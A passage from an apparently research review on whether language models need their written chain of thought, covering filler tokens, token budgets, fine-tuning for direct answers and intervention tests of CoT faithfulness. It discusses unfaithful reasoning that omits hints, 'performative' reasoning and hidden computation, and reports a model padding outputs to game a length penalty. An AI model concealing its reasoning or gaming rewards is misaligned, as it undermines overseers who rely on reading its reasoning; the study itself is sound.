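| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
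| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

The gains for Opus 4.5 are much larger than chance would explain. Its 11-point gain in arithmetic has a 95% margin of error of only about 4.4 points, even ignoring the pairing. Baherwani and colleagues report gains of up to 13 points across all their tests, but say these are small compared with what CoT adds on the same problems. If Opus 4.5 solved nearly all the arithmetic problems with CoT, counting numbers would reduce the gap between its accuracy with and without CoT from about 54 points to about 43. It would still seem to need written steps on a large share of the problems.

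#### Which filler, and after which examples

The team tried 17 kinds of filler, including digits of pi, prime numbers, US states and the repeated word "pause". For Qwen3-235B, the best choice depended on how many solved examples the prompt contained. Random numbers and digits of pi lowered its accuracy on multiplication when the prompt had no examples and raised it when there were ten. The kinds of filler that lowered accuracy most without examples generally raised it most with them. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 kinds lowered accuracy without examples, while all 17 raised it with two examples.

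Qwen3-235B's results in the table could therefore mislead. After ten examples, filler made of counting numbers didn't help it with multiplication, but other kinds of filler did, and all 17 kinds helped it count variables. An experimenter who tried only counting numbers on multiplication would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't benefit from filler.

If an experimenter tries 17 kinds of filler on one set of problems and reports the best score, that score will be somewhat too high, because the top filler wins partly by luck. To avoid this, the experimenter can choose the filler on one half of the problems and report its score on the other half. The experimenter should choose the CoT prompt just as carefully. If the direct condition gets the best of 17 prompts and the CoT condition gets a single untested one, the measured gap between them will be too small.

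The position of the filler also matters. Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points on multiplication when the word "pause" was repeated after the question, but only 1.6 points, which is within the range of chance, when it was repeated before the question. Each token in a transformer can draw only on earlier text, so the model can't use filler that comes first to process the question. Removing the sentence that told the model about the filler made no difference, so the model was probably not just following an instruction to take its time.

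#### Filler and near-zero accuracy

Filler didn't help when a model's accuracy was close to zero. Qwen3.5-397B stayed at 0.0% on multiplication without examples under every kind of filler, and the team's own copy stayed at about 1% on arithmetic. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that a model needs some minimum ability at a task before filler can help. The multiplication result is poor support for this, because the same model scored 90.6% with examples. It had the ability, but filler didn't make up for the lack of examples in the prompt.

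The comparison across models is better evidence. Six of the seven open-weight models scored below 25% on arithmetic without filler, and adding filler changed their scores by between −2.9 and +1.5 points. On multiplication, four of those six either gained between 3 and 6 points or were already near the maximum. But low accuracy isn't the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V3.2 started at 34.5% on arithmetic and gained nothing, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 started slightly lower and gained nearly 9 points.

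Brauer and colleagues found large gains from low starting points on other tasks. They gave two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, five solved examples that contained filler. On short systems of equations, such as finding 3*y* − 79 when *x* = 51 and *y* = 2*x* − 21, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. Dots, counting numbers and the alphabet all worked about equally well on these questions, but accuracy with scrambled sequences was about 10 points lower.

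On a harder version, where the model had to recall two facts and add them, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose by only 3 points, from 21% to 24%. As with CoT, the small net change is the difference between larger numbers of gains and losses. In one comparison on 1,500 questions, filler turned 135 wrong answers into right ones, and the reported significance from McNemar's test implies that roughly 80 right answers became wrong.

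The same team tested whether a model could write its own filler. They told Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, not to reason in words, and it wrote only filler in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens, compared with 28.7% without filler. The other 29% of attempts might have involved harder problems, as with Opus 4.5, and leaving them out would then have raised the measured accuracy. But a prefilled version of the test showed a similar rise, from 31% to 46%.

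#### What the extra tokens do

The models may use the filler to carry on calculating, but the accuracy results don't establish that they do. Baherwani and colleagues warn against attributing the gain to extra computation alone. Adding tokens also moves the answer to a later position in the text and changes how the network distributes its attention.

They tested this on Qwen3-235B by blocking the filler tokens from drawing on anything before them, including the question. If the model used the filler to work on the problem, this should have removed the gain from filler. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy on multiplication was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with counting numbers as filler, and 60.7% with the same filler blocked. In a second set of runs, the figures were 41.8%, 47.2% and 48.8%. In this setting, at least, the gain cannot have come from the model working on the problem during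 the filler.

Filler such as dots may help by giving the model room for parallel calculation, or merely by shifting its attention. In either case the model reached the right answer without written reasoning, so the higher score is the better estimate of what it can do directly. The cause matters a good deal for what a model can do in secret, but less for the accuracy gap. Since dots carry no result back to the first layer, these gains are compatible with the limits on serial computation in one pass.

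### Equal amounts of computation

Besides adding filler tokens to the direct answer, researchers can make the comparison fairer by giving both conditions the same token budget and letting the model use it differently. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, did this mainly with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. This model normally writes a long passage of thinking, with false starts and checks, and then a tidy solution with a final answer. In their NoThinking condition, they prefilled the thinking passage with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and the model went straight to the solution.

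With NoThinking, the model still wrote out the steps of its solution and used only two to five times fewer tokens than usual, so this isn't a direct answer in the sense used here. A good score shows that the model didn't need the long search before the solution, but not that it could have answered without written reasoning.

To equalise the budgets, the team stopped the model at a fixed number of tokens and made it give a final answer. With 700 tokens on the 2023 AMC, an American school math competition, NoThinking scored 51.3% and ordinary thinking scored 28.9%. Much of this difference arises because the 700-token limit interrupts the model's usual search. With about 3,500 tokens, ordinary thinking did better on single answers. On LiveCodeBench, thinking did better even with small budgets, probably because the model wrote almost as much without its thinking passage.

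On two tests of formal theorem proving, with no token limit on either method, NoThinking did about as well as ordinary thinking while using less than a third of the tokens. The proofs were hard, so easy questions don't explain the small gap. Ma and colleagues don't settle on a reason for it.

#### Success in any of several attempts

The more striking results concern several attempts at each problem. Ma and colleagues report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and gets *c* of them right, the estimate for that problem is

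pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen attempts are wrong. Suppose that a model is right on 2 of 10 attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt is 20%, but its pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Without token limits, NoThinking trailed on single attempts at most of the tests but caught up as the number of attempts, *k*, grew. With equal token limits on each attempt, it led at every *k* above 1. These results may not show that a few quick attempts can replace long reasoning.

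But pass@*k* counts a problem as solved even if the model cannot identify which of its attempts is right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing reaches a pass@8 of 90%. Guessing is much less of a problem in a math competition where the answer is a number, but a user who gets 16 different answers still needs some way of choosing among them.

Ma and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when one answer must be chosen from several attempts. On the 2025 AIME, with 3,500 tokens per attempt, at least one attempt was right on 53.7% of problems with NoThinking and 40.0% with ordinary thinking. When the team took the most common answer instead, the scores were 33.3% and 30.0%. NoThinking's lead fell from 13.7 points to 3.3, which is one problem out of the year's 30. Choosing the attempt with the highest model confidence lowered NoThinking's score further, to 20.0%.

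Theorem proving is different because a program can check each proof. The user can discard the failures, so pass@*k* is an accuracy they could get in practice. With this check, several NoThinking attempts matched one run of ordinary thinking while using a quarter of the tokens.

Where no such check exists, comparing many short attempts with one long one mostly measures waiting time. On a set of olympiad math problems, NoThinking with several attempts scored 55.8% and took a ninth of the time of one unrestricted run of ordinary thinking, which scored 54.1%. The attempts ran in parallel, so the time depended only on the longest one. Sixteen attempts, each a ninth as long as the full run, would use nearly twice as many tokens in total.

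Comparing methods at equal token budgets does not show whether a model needs written reasoning. If a model solves a problem with 5,000 tokens of reasoning and fails with 700 tokens of any kind, it needed more than 700 tokens under those conditions. If it also solves the problem with 5,000 tokens spread over ten short attempts, it did not need the long chain, but it may still have needed some written reasoning. Testing whether it could have answered without written reasoning requires comparing its accuracy with chain of thought to its accuracy when it answers directly.

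### Training the model to answer directly

Fine-tuning can raise direct accuracy much further than prompts or filler, which don't change the model's weights. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) is a clear example. In its task, a model reads a research goal and descriptions of two methods, then says which method did better on a benchmark. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 such pairs. One version learned to output only a label for the better method, and several others learned to write reasoning first. The scores below come from a test of 1,750 pairs compiled by another research group.

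| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Untrained, direct answer | 2.69% |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 20.06% |
| Trained to answer directly | 63.43% |
| Trained to reason, by reinforcement learning alone (DAPO) | 65.94% |
| Trained to reason, on examples and then by reinforcement learning (Dr. GRPO) | 67.49% |

Before training, the model appeared to depend heavily on its reasoning, scoring more than seven times as high with it as without. After training, the version that answers directly scored three times as high as the untrained model did with reasoning, and came within about 4 points of the best version trained to reason.

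#### A score of 2.69% on a question with two answers

The untrained direct score is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so inability alone can't explain it. The score is low partly because Mule and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the pair as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. Under this rule, a model that guesses independently each time would score 25%, and one that always picks the first idea would score 0%.

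The untrained model was close to that extreme. On another test, which the team compiled from fields outside language processing, the model without reasoning chose the same idea in both orders for only 5.35% of pairs. It was right on 3.55% of pairs, or about two thirds of those where it chose consistently. With reasoning, it chose consistently for 19.34% of pairs and was right on 12.62%, again about two thirds. On that test, reasoning seems to have made the model less sensitive to the order of the ideas without making its consistent choices more accurate, although the two sets of consistent pairs differ and may not be equally hard.

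The same preference for a position probably accounts for most of the 2.69%. Formatting failures may have contributed, but Mule and colleagues don't report how many answers they couldn't read, so the size of that effect is unknown. Either way, the 17-point gap before training is weak evidence that the task required reasoning.

Training for direct answers discouraged the model from favouring a position, because the training data contained each pair in both orders with the label reversed. The model also learned something about the task. On the main test, the share of right answers among its consistent choices rose from 69% before this training to 82% after it.

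#### What the versions trained to reason actually wrote

Another complication is that the two versions at the bottom of the table hardly reasoned. The one trained only by reinforcement learning stopped writing out reasoning partway through training, because it could earn the full reward without doing so. When the team added a penalty for short responses, it padded its responses by repeating the same three or four sentences before the answer. The other version's reasoning shrank during training to about one superficial sentence, such as a claim that one idea was more recent when neither description gave a date.

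Two other versions did write coherent reasoning but scored 56.46% and 61.83%, below the version trained to answer directly. On the team's main test, the direct version scored 77.1% and the best reasoning version scored 72.7%. On the test from other fields, three of the four reasoning versions scored slightly higher than the direct version, by up to 3.4 points. Together, these results suggest that a model of this size can learn the task about equally well with or without useful written reasoning.

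#### Removing the steps gradually

The forecasting task may not involve many dependent steps, so it's less surprising that a model can learn to do it without writing out steps. Math problems are a harder test. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) fine-tuned a model while progressively removing steps from the CoTs it learned from, until it had to produce the answer alone. According to a summary by Baherwani and colleagues, the resulting model scored more than 50% on GSM8K with no visible reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 18.5% when answering directly in experiments by Sprague and colleagues. The models and set-ups differ, but the contrast indicates how far training might close a gap between direct and CoT accuracy that looks large under prompting alone.

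Training doesn't always teach a model to use filler better. Baherwani and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-235B, using both fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved the model's performance on the tasks, but neither method produced an advantage from filler that persisted in tests after training.

A better prompt shows what the existing model could already do. In these experiments, success after training shows that the architecture doesn't need the CoT, but not that the original model could have answered without it. Mule and colleagues' 63.43% may partly reflect knowledge about research methods that Qwen3-8B lacked before training.

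Training a model to give bare answers on questions unrelated to the test could help separate existing ability from new learning. This training would teach the model the format and the habit of answering at once, but nothing about the test's subject. If direct accuracy then rose sharply, the earlier direct score probably understated what the model could do. New learning would be the more likely explanation if accuracy rose only after training on the subject.

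### When the chain of thought is the one cut short

Experimenters can also treat the CoT condition unfairly, which makes reasoning look less useful than it is. The usual cause is a limit on output length. A limit of a few hundred tokens doesn't affect a bare answer but may cut off a CoT before it reaches an answer, so giving both conditions the same limit doesn't make the comparison fair. Ghoshal and colleagues' small code-writing model lost part of its score this way.

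In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) limited how much GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 could reason on math problems. For each model and condition, they first measured how many tokens the model used without a limit, then capped it at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number.

With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with CoT and 53% when told to give no reasoning. With 30% of its usual tokens, it scored 7% with CoT and 47% without. At the tightest limit, Gemini 3 Flash scored 17% with CoT and 67% without. The token limits make CoT look seriously harmful in these results. But Grok 4.1 still scored between 80% and 90% with 30% of its usual tokens, so a limit that sharply lowers one model's accuracy with CoT may barely affect another's.

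Su and colleagues suggest that an incomplete chain misleads a model because it draws a wrong conclusion from half-finished steps. A simpler possibility is that many outputs ended before the model gave any answer, and would have been scored as wrong whatever the model had worked out. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by prompting the model for a final answer when the tokens ran out. Without such a step, a low score doesn't show whether the model was misled or cut off.

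The direct condition in this experiment is also doubtful, because it relied only on the system prompt to stop the models from reasoning. An answer to an AIME problem is a whole number of at most three digits, so a tenth of the tokens in a bare answer would be less than one token. Gemini could hardly have scored 67% with a tenth of its tokens if it had been writing bare answers, which suggests that its unrestricted replies were longer and may have included some working. The scores are also all close to multiples of one thirtieth, which is consistent with a test of just 30 problems. With so few problems, the 95% margin of error on a score of 53% is about 18 points. DeepSeek's drop with half its tokens is too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences between the conditions could be.

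Experimenters can guard against accidentally cutting off outputs by setting the output limit well above the longest CoT they expect and reporting how many outputs reach it. If a model scores 60% with CoT and 15% of its outputs stop at the limit without an answer, its accuracy with enough room would be between 60% and 75%. If its direct accuracy is 55%, the gap between CoT and direct accuracy could be anywhere from 5 to 20 points.

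## Interventions on the written reasoning

The accuracy gap between runs with and without a chain of thought (CoT) can't show what the CoT did in the run that contained it. A model might write a full CoT that has no effect on its answer. Researchers test for this by changing the CoT while keeping the question the same, then checking whether the answer changes.

### Cutting the reasoning short

In their early answering test, Lanham and colleagues collected 100 CoTs per question from their 175-billion-parameter model and split each into sentences, usually three to six. They gave the model the question with none of the sentences, then with the first, then with the first two, and so on, asking for an answer each time. They recorded how often this answer matched the one the model gave after the complete CoT.

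Take some invented results for CoTs of four sentences:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers that match the final one | 40% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 100% |

Plotting the matches against the share of the CoT kept gives a curve that ends at 100%. The area-over-the-curve score is the area between this curve and a flat line at 100%. With straight lines between the points, the area under the curve is 0.675, so the score is 0.325. A model that gives its final answer from the start scores 0, and the score is higher the later the model settles on its answer. Lanham and colleagues calculated the score for each length of CoT and averaged the results, giving more weight to the more common lengths.

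The curve's value at zero sentences is close to the same-answer rate, and the rest of the curve shows where in the text the answer changes. If the model gives its final answer with no sentences, it didn't need the CoT to reach that answer. If it first gives that answer after two of four sentences, it didn't need the last two but may have needed the first two.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) estimates the point in each chain of thought where gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, settles on its answer, then alters numbers either before or after that point. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when 20% of the numbers before that point were altered, and in 95% when 20% of the numbers after it were altered.

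### Inserting mistakes

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the model would follow a mistake in its CoT. They had another language model rewrite one sentence of the CoT to contain an error. They then replaced the original sentence with this version, deleted everything after it, let the tested model continue the CoT from there, and asked for the answer.

In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied these and correctly chose 7.2%. When the team introduced a mistake into the reasoning by changing 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%. Because the answer changed, this counted as a case where the model had used its CoT.

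The option nearest to 6% was 7.2%. If the model had chosen that, its answer would have stayed the same, and the test would have missed that it followed the mistake. The test can also wrongly attribute a changed answer to the mistake, because the model chose its words with some randomness and some answers might have changed even if it had continued from the original sentence.

### Answers that change without improving

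The table gives both scores for the eight multiple-choice tests, next to the gain in accuracy from CoT:

| Test | Gain from CoT (points) | Early-answering score | Inserted-mistakes score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AQuA | 15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | 4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
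| ARC-Challenge | 2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The tests rank in almost the same order under both interventions, but Lanham and colleagues found little correlation between the scores and the gain in accuracy. The figures support this once AQuA is excluded. The linear correlation between the gain and the early-answering score is about 0.7 across all eight tests, but about −0.1 across the other seven.

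CoT raised accuracy by almost the same amount on LogiQA and ARC-Easy, but their early-answering scores were 0.26 and 0.02. On ARC-Easy, the model's accuracy was close to 100% with and without CoT, so few of its answers could change. On LogiQA, its accuracy was 42% without CoT and 43% with it, so every answer could have changed. Out of 100 questions, the model could have been right on 42 without CoT and on a different 43 with it, and have switched from one wrong answer to another on the remaining 15.

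A model can therefore use its reasoning even when the accuracy gap is near zero. On HellaSwag, the CoT changed some answers and made them worse on balance. A high score also doesn't prove that the reasoning was good, because a model that gives two options nearly equal probability may switch after any change to the text. This could explain part of LogiQA's score.

### What the model has settled on and what it has written

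Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, applied early answering to two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They used a corrected version of MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, and tried to predict the model's final answer from each point in its CoT in three ways:

- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, predicted the answer from the activations up to that point.
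- The model itself had to answer at once, as in Lanham and colleagues' test.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer that it had settled on, or none if the text didn't yet indicate one.

On MMLU, the probes and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the CoT, while the reader could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and generally improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They measure this by comparing how steeply accuracy rises along the CoT for the reader and for each of the other methods. A value near zero means the two accuracies rise at about the same rate.

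| Model and test | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond is very strong for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS. This is consistent with the idea that MMLU mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond requires several steps that build on one another.

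These values mainly concern faithfulness, because they depend on what the text reveals. If the answer were added to the start of an otherwise unchanged CoT, the reader would be right immediately and the measure would fall, but the model's need for the CoT would be the same. The accuracy of the forced answers at the very start is the evidence about necessity. On MMLU, these answers already matched most final answers, so most of the reasoning was optional. On GPQA-Diamond, they were close to guessing, so the model probably needed at least some of it.

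DeepSeek-R1 didn't need all of its written reasoning to keep most of its accuracy. Boppana and colleagues stopped the model once a probe was confident enough in its prediction of the answer, then used that prediction as the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a confidence threshold of 80% kept 97% of the model's accuracy and saved half the tokens. On MMLU, a threshold of 95% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens.

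The averages for MMLU also combine different kinds of question. When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence in the final answer was over 90% from the first step. On a question about Python 3, the probe's top prediction was at first an answer that was right for Python 2, and it changed at about the point where the model's reasoning reached the difference between the versions. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence was 90% or higher throughout.

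### Recovering from a mistake

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used inserted mistakes to compare easy and hard tasks. They took questions that a model had answered correctly with at least three steps of reasoning, altered one step, and made the model continue from there. The table shows how often it then gave a wrong answer:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
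| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The kind of mistake doesn't explain the pattern, because altered numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and in 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. Faulty scoring explains part of it. Human annotators checked a random sample of BIG-Bench Hard cases and found that the model had followed the mistake in 24% of them, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The 24% is still higher than the 15% they found on MMLU.

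Jia and Mu conclude that the model does not use its CoT on easy tasks. This conflicts with the accuracy comparisons. Tests by Sprague and colleagues indicate that Llama 3.1 8B needs written reasoning for most of the GSM8K problems it solves, yet in the intervention tests it usually recovered from a mistake in that reasoning.

Both results can be true because the model could still see the question and write without a length limit after the mistake, so it could redo the altered step and the steps that followed. Recovery shows that the model didn't depend on one particular sentence, but not that it could have answered without any written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often reach the right answer after an inserted error, and the same limitation applies. One of its variants ends the reasoning immediately after the error,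 which is a stricter test because the model has no room to redo the work.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain the difference between these designs in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*. They define the potential of a partial CoT as the probability that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from there, and estimate it from 128 continuations. They point out that the model may still need to write a step that leaves the potential unchanged. Suppose a model always gets a long multiplication right when it writes it out. Its potential is then the same before and after the multiplication, but it would probably fail if it had to answer before doing it.

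An average curve of the potential can hide differences between individual CoTs. On the 2024 AIME, the potential rose steadily in only 42% of the CoTs in which Qwen2.5-7B reached a right answer. In others, it jumped at one key step or fell while the model followed a dead end. In 14%, it stayed near zero until very late. Bachmann and colleagues attribute these cases almost entirely to lucky guesses, where the written reasoning had not led the model to the answer.

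### Following text without needing it

A model that follows a mistake in its written reasoning has been influenced by the text, but it may not have needed the text. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows how easily influence can be confused with need. He gave models worked solutions to GSM8K problems that ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Altering the last third of the solution cut Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while altering the first or middle third did no harm. Once Garcia had removed the answer line, altering the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, which suggests that the larger drop came mostly from the answer line rather than the reasoning before it.

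He then combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong answer lines:

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The model mostly repeated the last line, even though it could work out the answer from the steps without that line. The effect was strong in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and almost absent in one with 32 billion, which followed a wrong answer line only 1% of the time. Results from small models may therefore not apply to large ones. Garcia also used solutions from the dataset rather than the models' own, so the test is more about how a model reads a finished CoT than how it uses one while writing it.

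The position of the answer also affects the scores used by Lanham and colleagues. In *CRoS* (2026), the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 and the inserted-mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54, depending on where a single sentence revealing the answer was placed in otherwise unchanged CoTs. The researchers were proposing a rival score, so they had an interest in finding faults with these two, but the scores vary a lot for a change that leaves the reasoning as it was.

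*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) used early answering, measuring the probability of a model's final answer after each tenth of its reasoning. For nearly all the models tested, the probability rose as they received more of the text. The paper takes this as a sign that the models were using their CoTs, which is a common reading of early answering results, but some of the rise could come from the models copying the answer if it appears only near the end of the text.

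Garcia recommends measuring accuracy on the question alone, the direct-answer condition, before altering any reasoning. On his GSM8K problems, Qwen 2.5-3B scored only 6% this way, so it needed the text, even if one line of it was enough. If it had scored 95%, keeping its accuracy after an alteration would not have shown which parts of the reasoning mattered.

### Text that the model would not have written

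Models rarely encounter a CoT that stops mid-argument or contains an error they would never make, so their response may reflect how strange the text is. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) avoids this problem by sampling many continuations from the model and selecting those with the property under study. In decision-making tasks, artificial edits had smaller and less stable effects than this resampling. Experiments that rely on edits alone might therefore underestimate the CoT's influence.

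Early answering can also overstate how much of its CoT a model needs. Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. As the CoT went on, the probe became better at predicting the final answer, but the forced answers did not. They suspect this is because the models would not normally see a prompt to answer partway through their reasoning. If so, the forced answers would make the models seem to settle on their answers later than they did.

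Harmless changes, such as paraphrases, can serve as a control. If an inserted mistake changes far more answers than a paraphrase in the same place, the content of the mistake is probably responsible. Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the beginning of each CoT, let the tested model write the rest, and found that accuracy stayed about the same. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) also includes paraphrases among its seven kinds of intervention, along with wrong steps and the opening of an unrelated CoT.

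### Removing steps

Another intervention deletes one step at a time and measures how far the probability of the model's answer moves. For a CoT with *T* steps and final answer *a*,

score = (1/*T*) × Σ | P(*a* given the full CoT) − P(*a* given the CoT without step *i*) |

Suppose the probability is 0.90 with all four steps, and 0.90, 0.85, 0.50 and 0.80 when each step in turn is missing. The changes are 0, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.10, so the score, which is their mean, is about 0.14. Researchers have taken a higher score to mean a more faithful CoT, because the answer depends on more of the stated steps.

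Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested the score against human judgement. They analysed 633 CoTs from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, taken from FaithCoT-Bench, where annotators had labelled each CoT as faithful or unfaithful. If the score worked as intended, a randomly chosen unfaithful CoT would usually score lower than a faithful one. This happened in only 35% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so the score tended to be higher for unfaithful CoTs.

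The reversal came mainly from questions the models got right, where the figure was 33%. On questions they got wrong, it was 47%, which is indistinguishable from chance. Among right answers, CoTs labelled faithful scored 0.230 on average, and those labelled post-hoc scored 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved the problem can work out a missing step again, while one that wrote a justification for a fixed answer depends on the exact text.

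Human labels are an imperfect standard because annotators see the text but not the computation. These annotators probably also knew which answers were right, and 69% of the CoTs they labelled unfaithful had wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal without annotators, in CoTs where a hint had changed the model's answer and the text never mentioned the hint. They concede that this is weaker support than it looks, because the faithful CoTs in that test all came from problems the model had solved without a hint, so it could probably replace a missing step.

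A low removal score for a step means that the model didn't need that step while it had all the others. Two steps may carry the same information, so that removing either one has no effect but removing both makes the answer wrong. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) addresses this by testing each step twice, once after the original steps and once after altered versions of them. This still tests only single steps, so a model could have a low removal score on every step and still fail without a CoT.

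### Reasoning that leaves out a hint

Some tests of faithfulness add a hint to the question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C without mentioning the professor, the test counts the chain of thought (CoT) as unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reproduced the usual result with three small models, finding at least 80% of the CoTs unfaithful by this test. But they argue that a CoT can leave something out and still describe part of the process that led to the answer.

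To check whether such CoTs had any influence, they replaced each one with three dots, a minimal form of filler. In many settings, this changed the answer for more than 20% of the CoTs that the hint test had flagged, and in one setting for 60%. They also separated two routes by which the hint could affect the answer. Suppose that the model gives C a probability of 10% after the original question and its own CoT. Then change one thing at a time:

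- Add the hint to the question but keep the original CoT. If the probability of C rises to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points.
- Keep the original question but use the CoT that the model wrote after seeing the hint. If the probability rises to 45%, the indirect effect, through the CoT, is 35 points.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the CoTs didn't mention the hint. The hint therefore affected the answers partly through the CoTs. Garcia's results suggest, however, that part of this effect may come from copying. If the CoT states that the answer is C, a small model may give that answer regardless of the reasoning before it.

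Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many CoTs per question. The chance that at least one CoT in 16 mentioned the professor was close to 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For subtler hints, it hardly rose with more CoTs. Where the chance rose, they took this as a sign that single CoTs are incomplete. They may be right, but an overseer usually has only one CoT to read, and it may still omit the hint. The model that judged whether a CoT mentioned the hint caught only 31% of the ones that did. The results of the other tests held when they kept only CoTs that contained none of the hint's wording.

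None of this shows that the models needed their CoTs. The hint gives an answer, so a model can adopt it without reasoning, and a positive direct effect means it partly did. The indirect effect shows only that the text also made the model more likely to give that answer.

One of their tests separates necessity from faithfulness particularly well. It uses a method by Tutek and colleagues (2025) that trains a model to forget the content of one reasoning step, then asks the question again without CoT. The test is applied only where the model originally gives the same answer with and without CoT, so the written reasoning was optional in every case. For at least half of these CoTs from Llama-3.2-3B, making the model forget one of the steps changed its direct answer. The model seems to have relied on the same information internally, even though it didn't need to write the step down. Bentham and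 colleagues had proposed a similar experiment. The evidence depends on how precisely the training targets the step, since damage to other knowledge could also change the answer.

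## Testing necessity on single questions

Altering a chain of thought (CoT) can show that a model used it on a question, but not that the model needed it. To test for need, researchers have to look at how the model answers that question directly, without a CoT. One failed attempt isn't enough to show need. If researchers know the right answer, they can measure how likely the model is to give it directly; otherwise, they can use the model's confidence in its direct answer as a sign of whether it needed the CoT.

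### Confidence in the direct answer

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, had models answer each question directly, then ran the model again with CoT only if its confidence was below a threshold. They wanted to save computation, but their results also show how well confidence predicts need. They compared four measures:

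- Perplexity is 1 divided by the average (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25, and higher values mean less confidence.
- The margin is the difference in probability between the model's most likely and second most likely predictions.
- For P(True), the researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of "true".
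- For verbalised confidence, the model states a number between 0 and 1.

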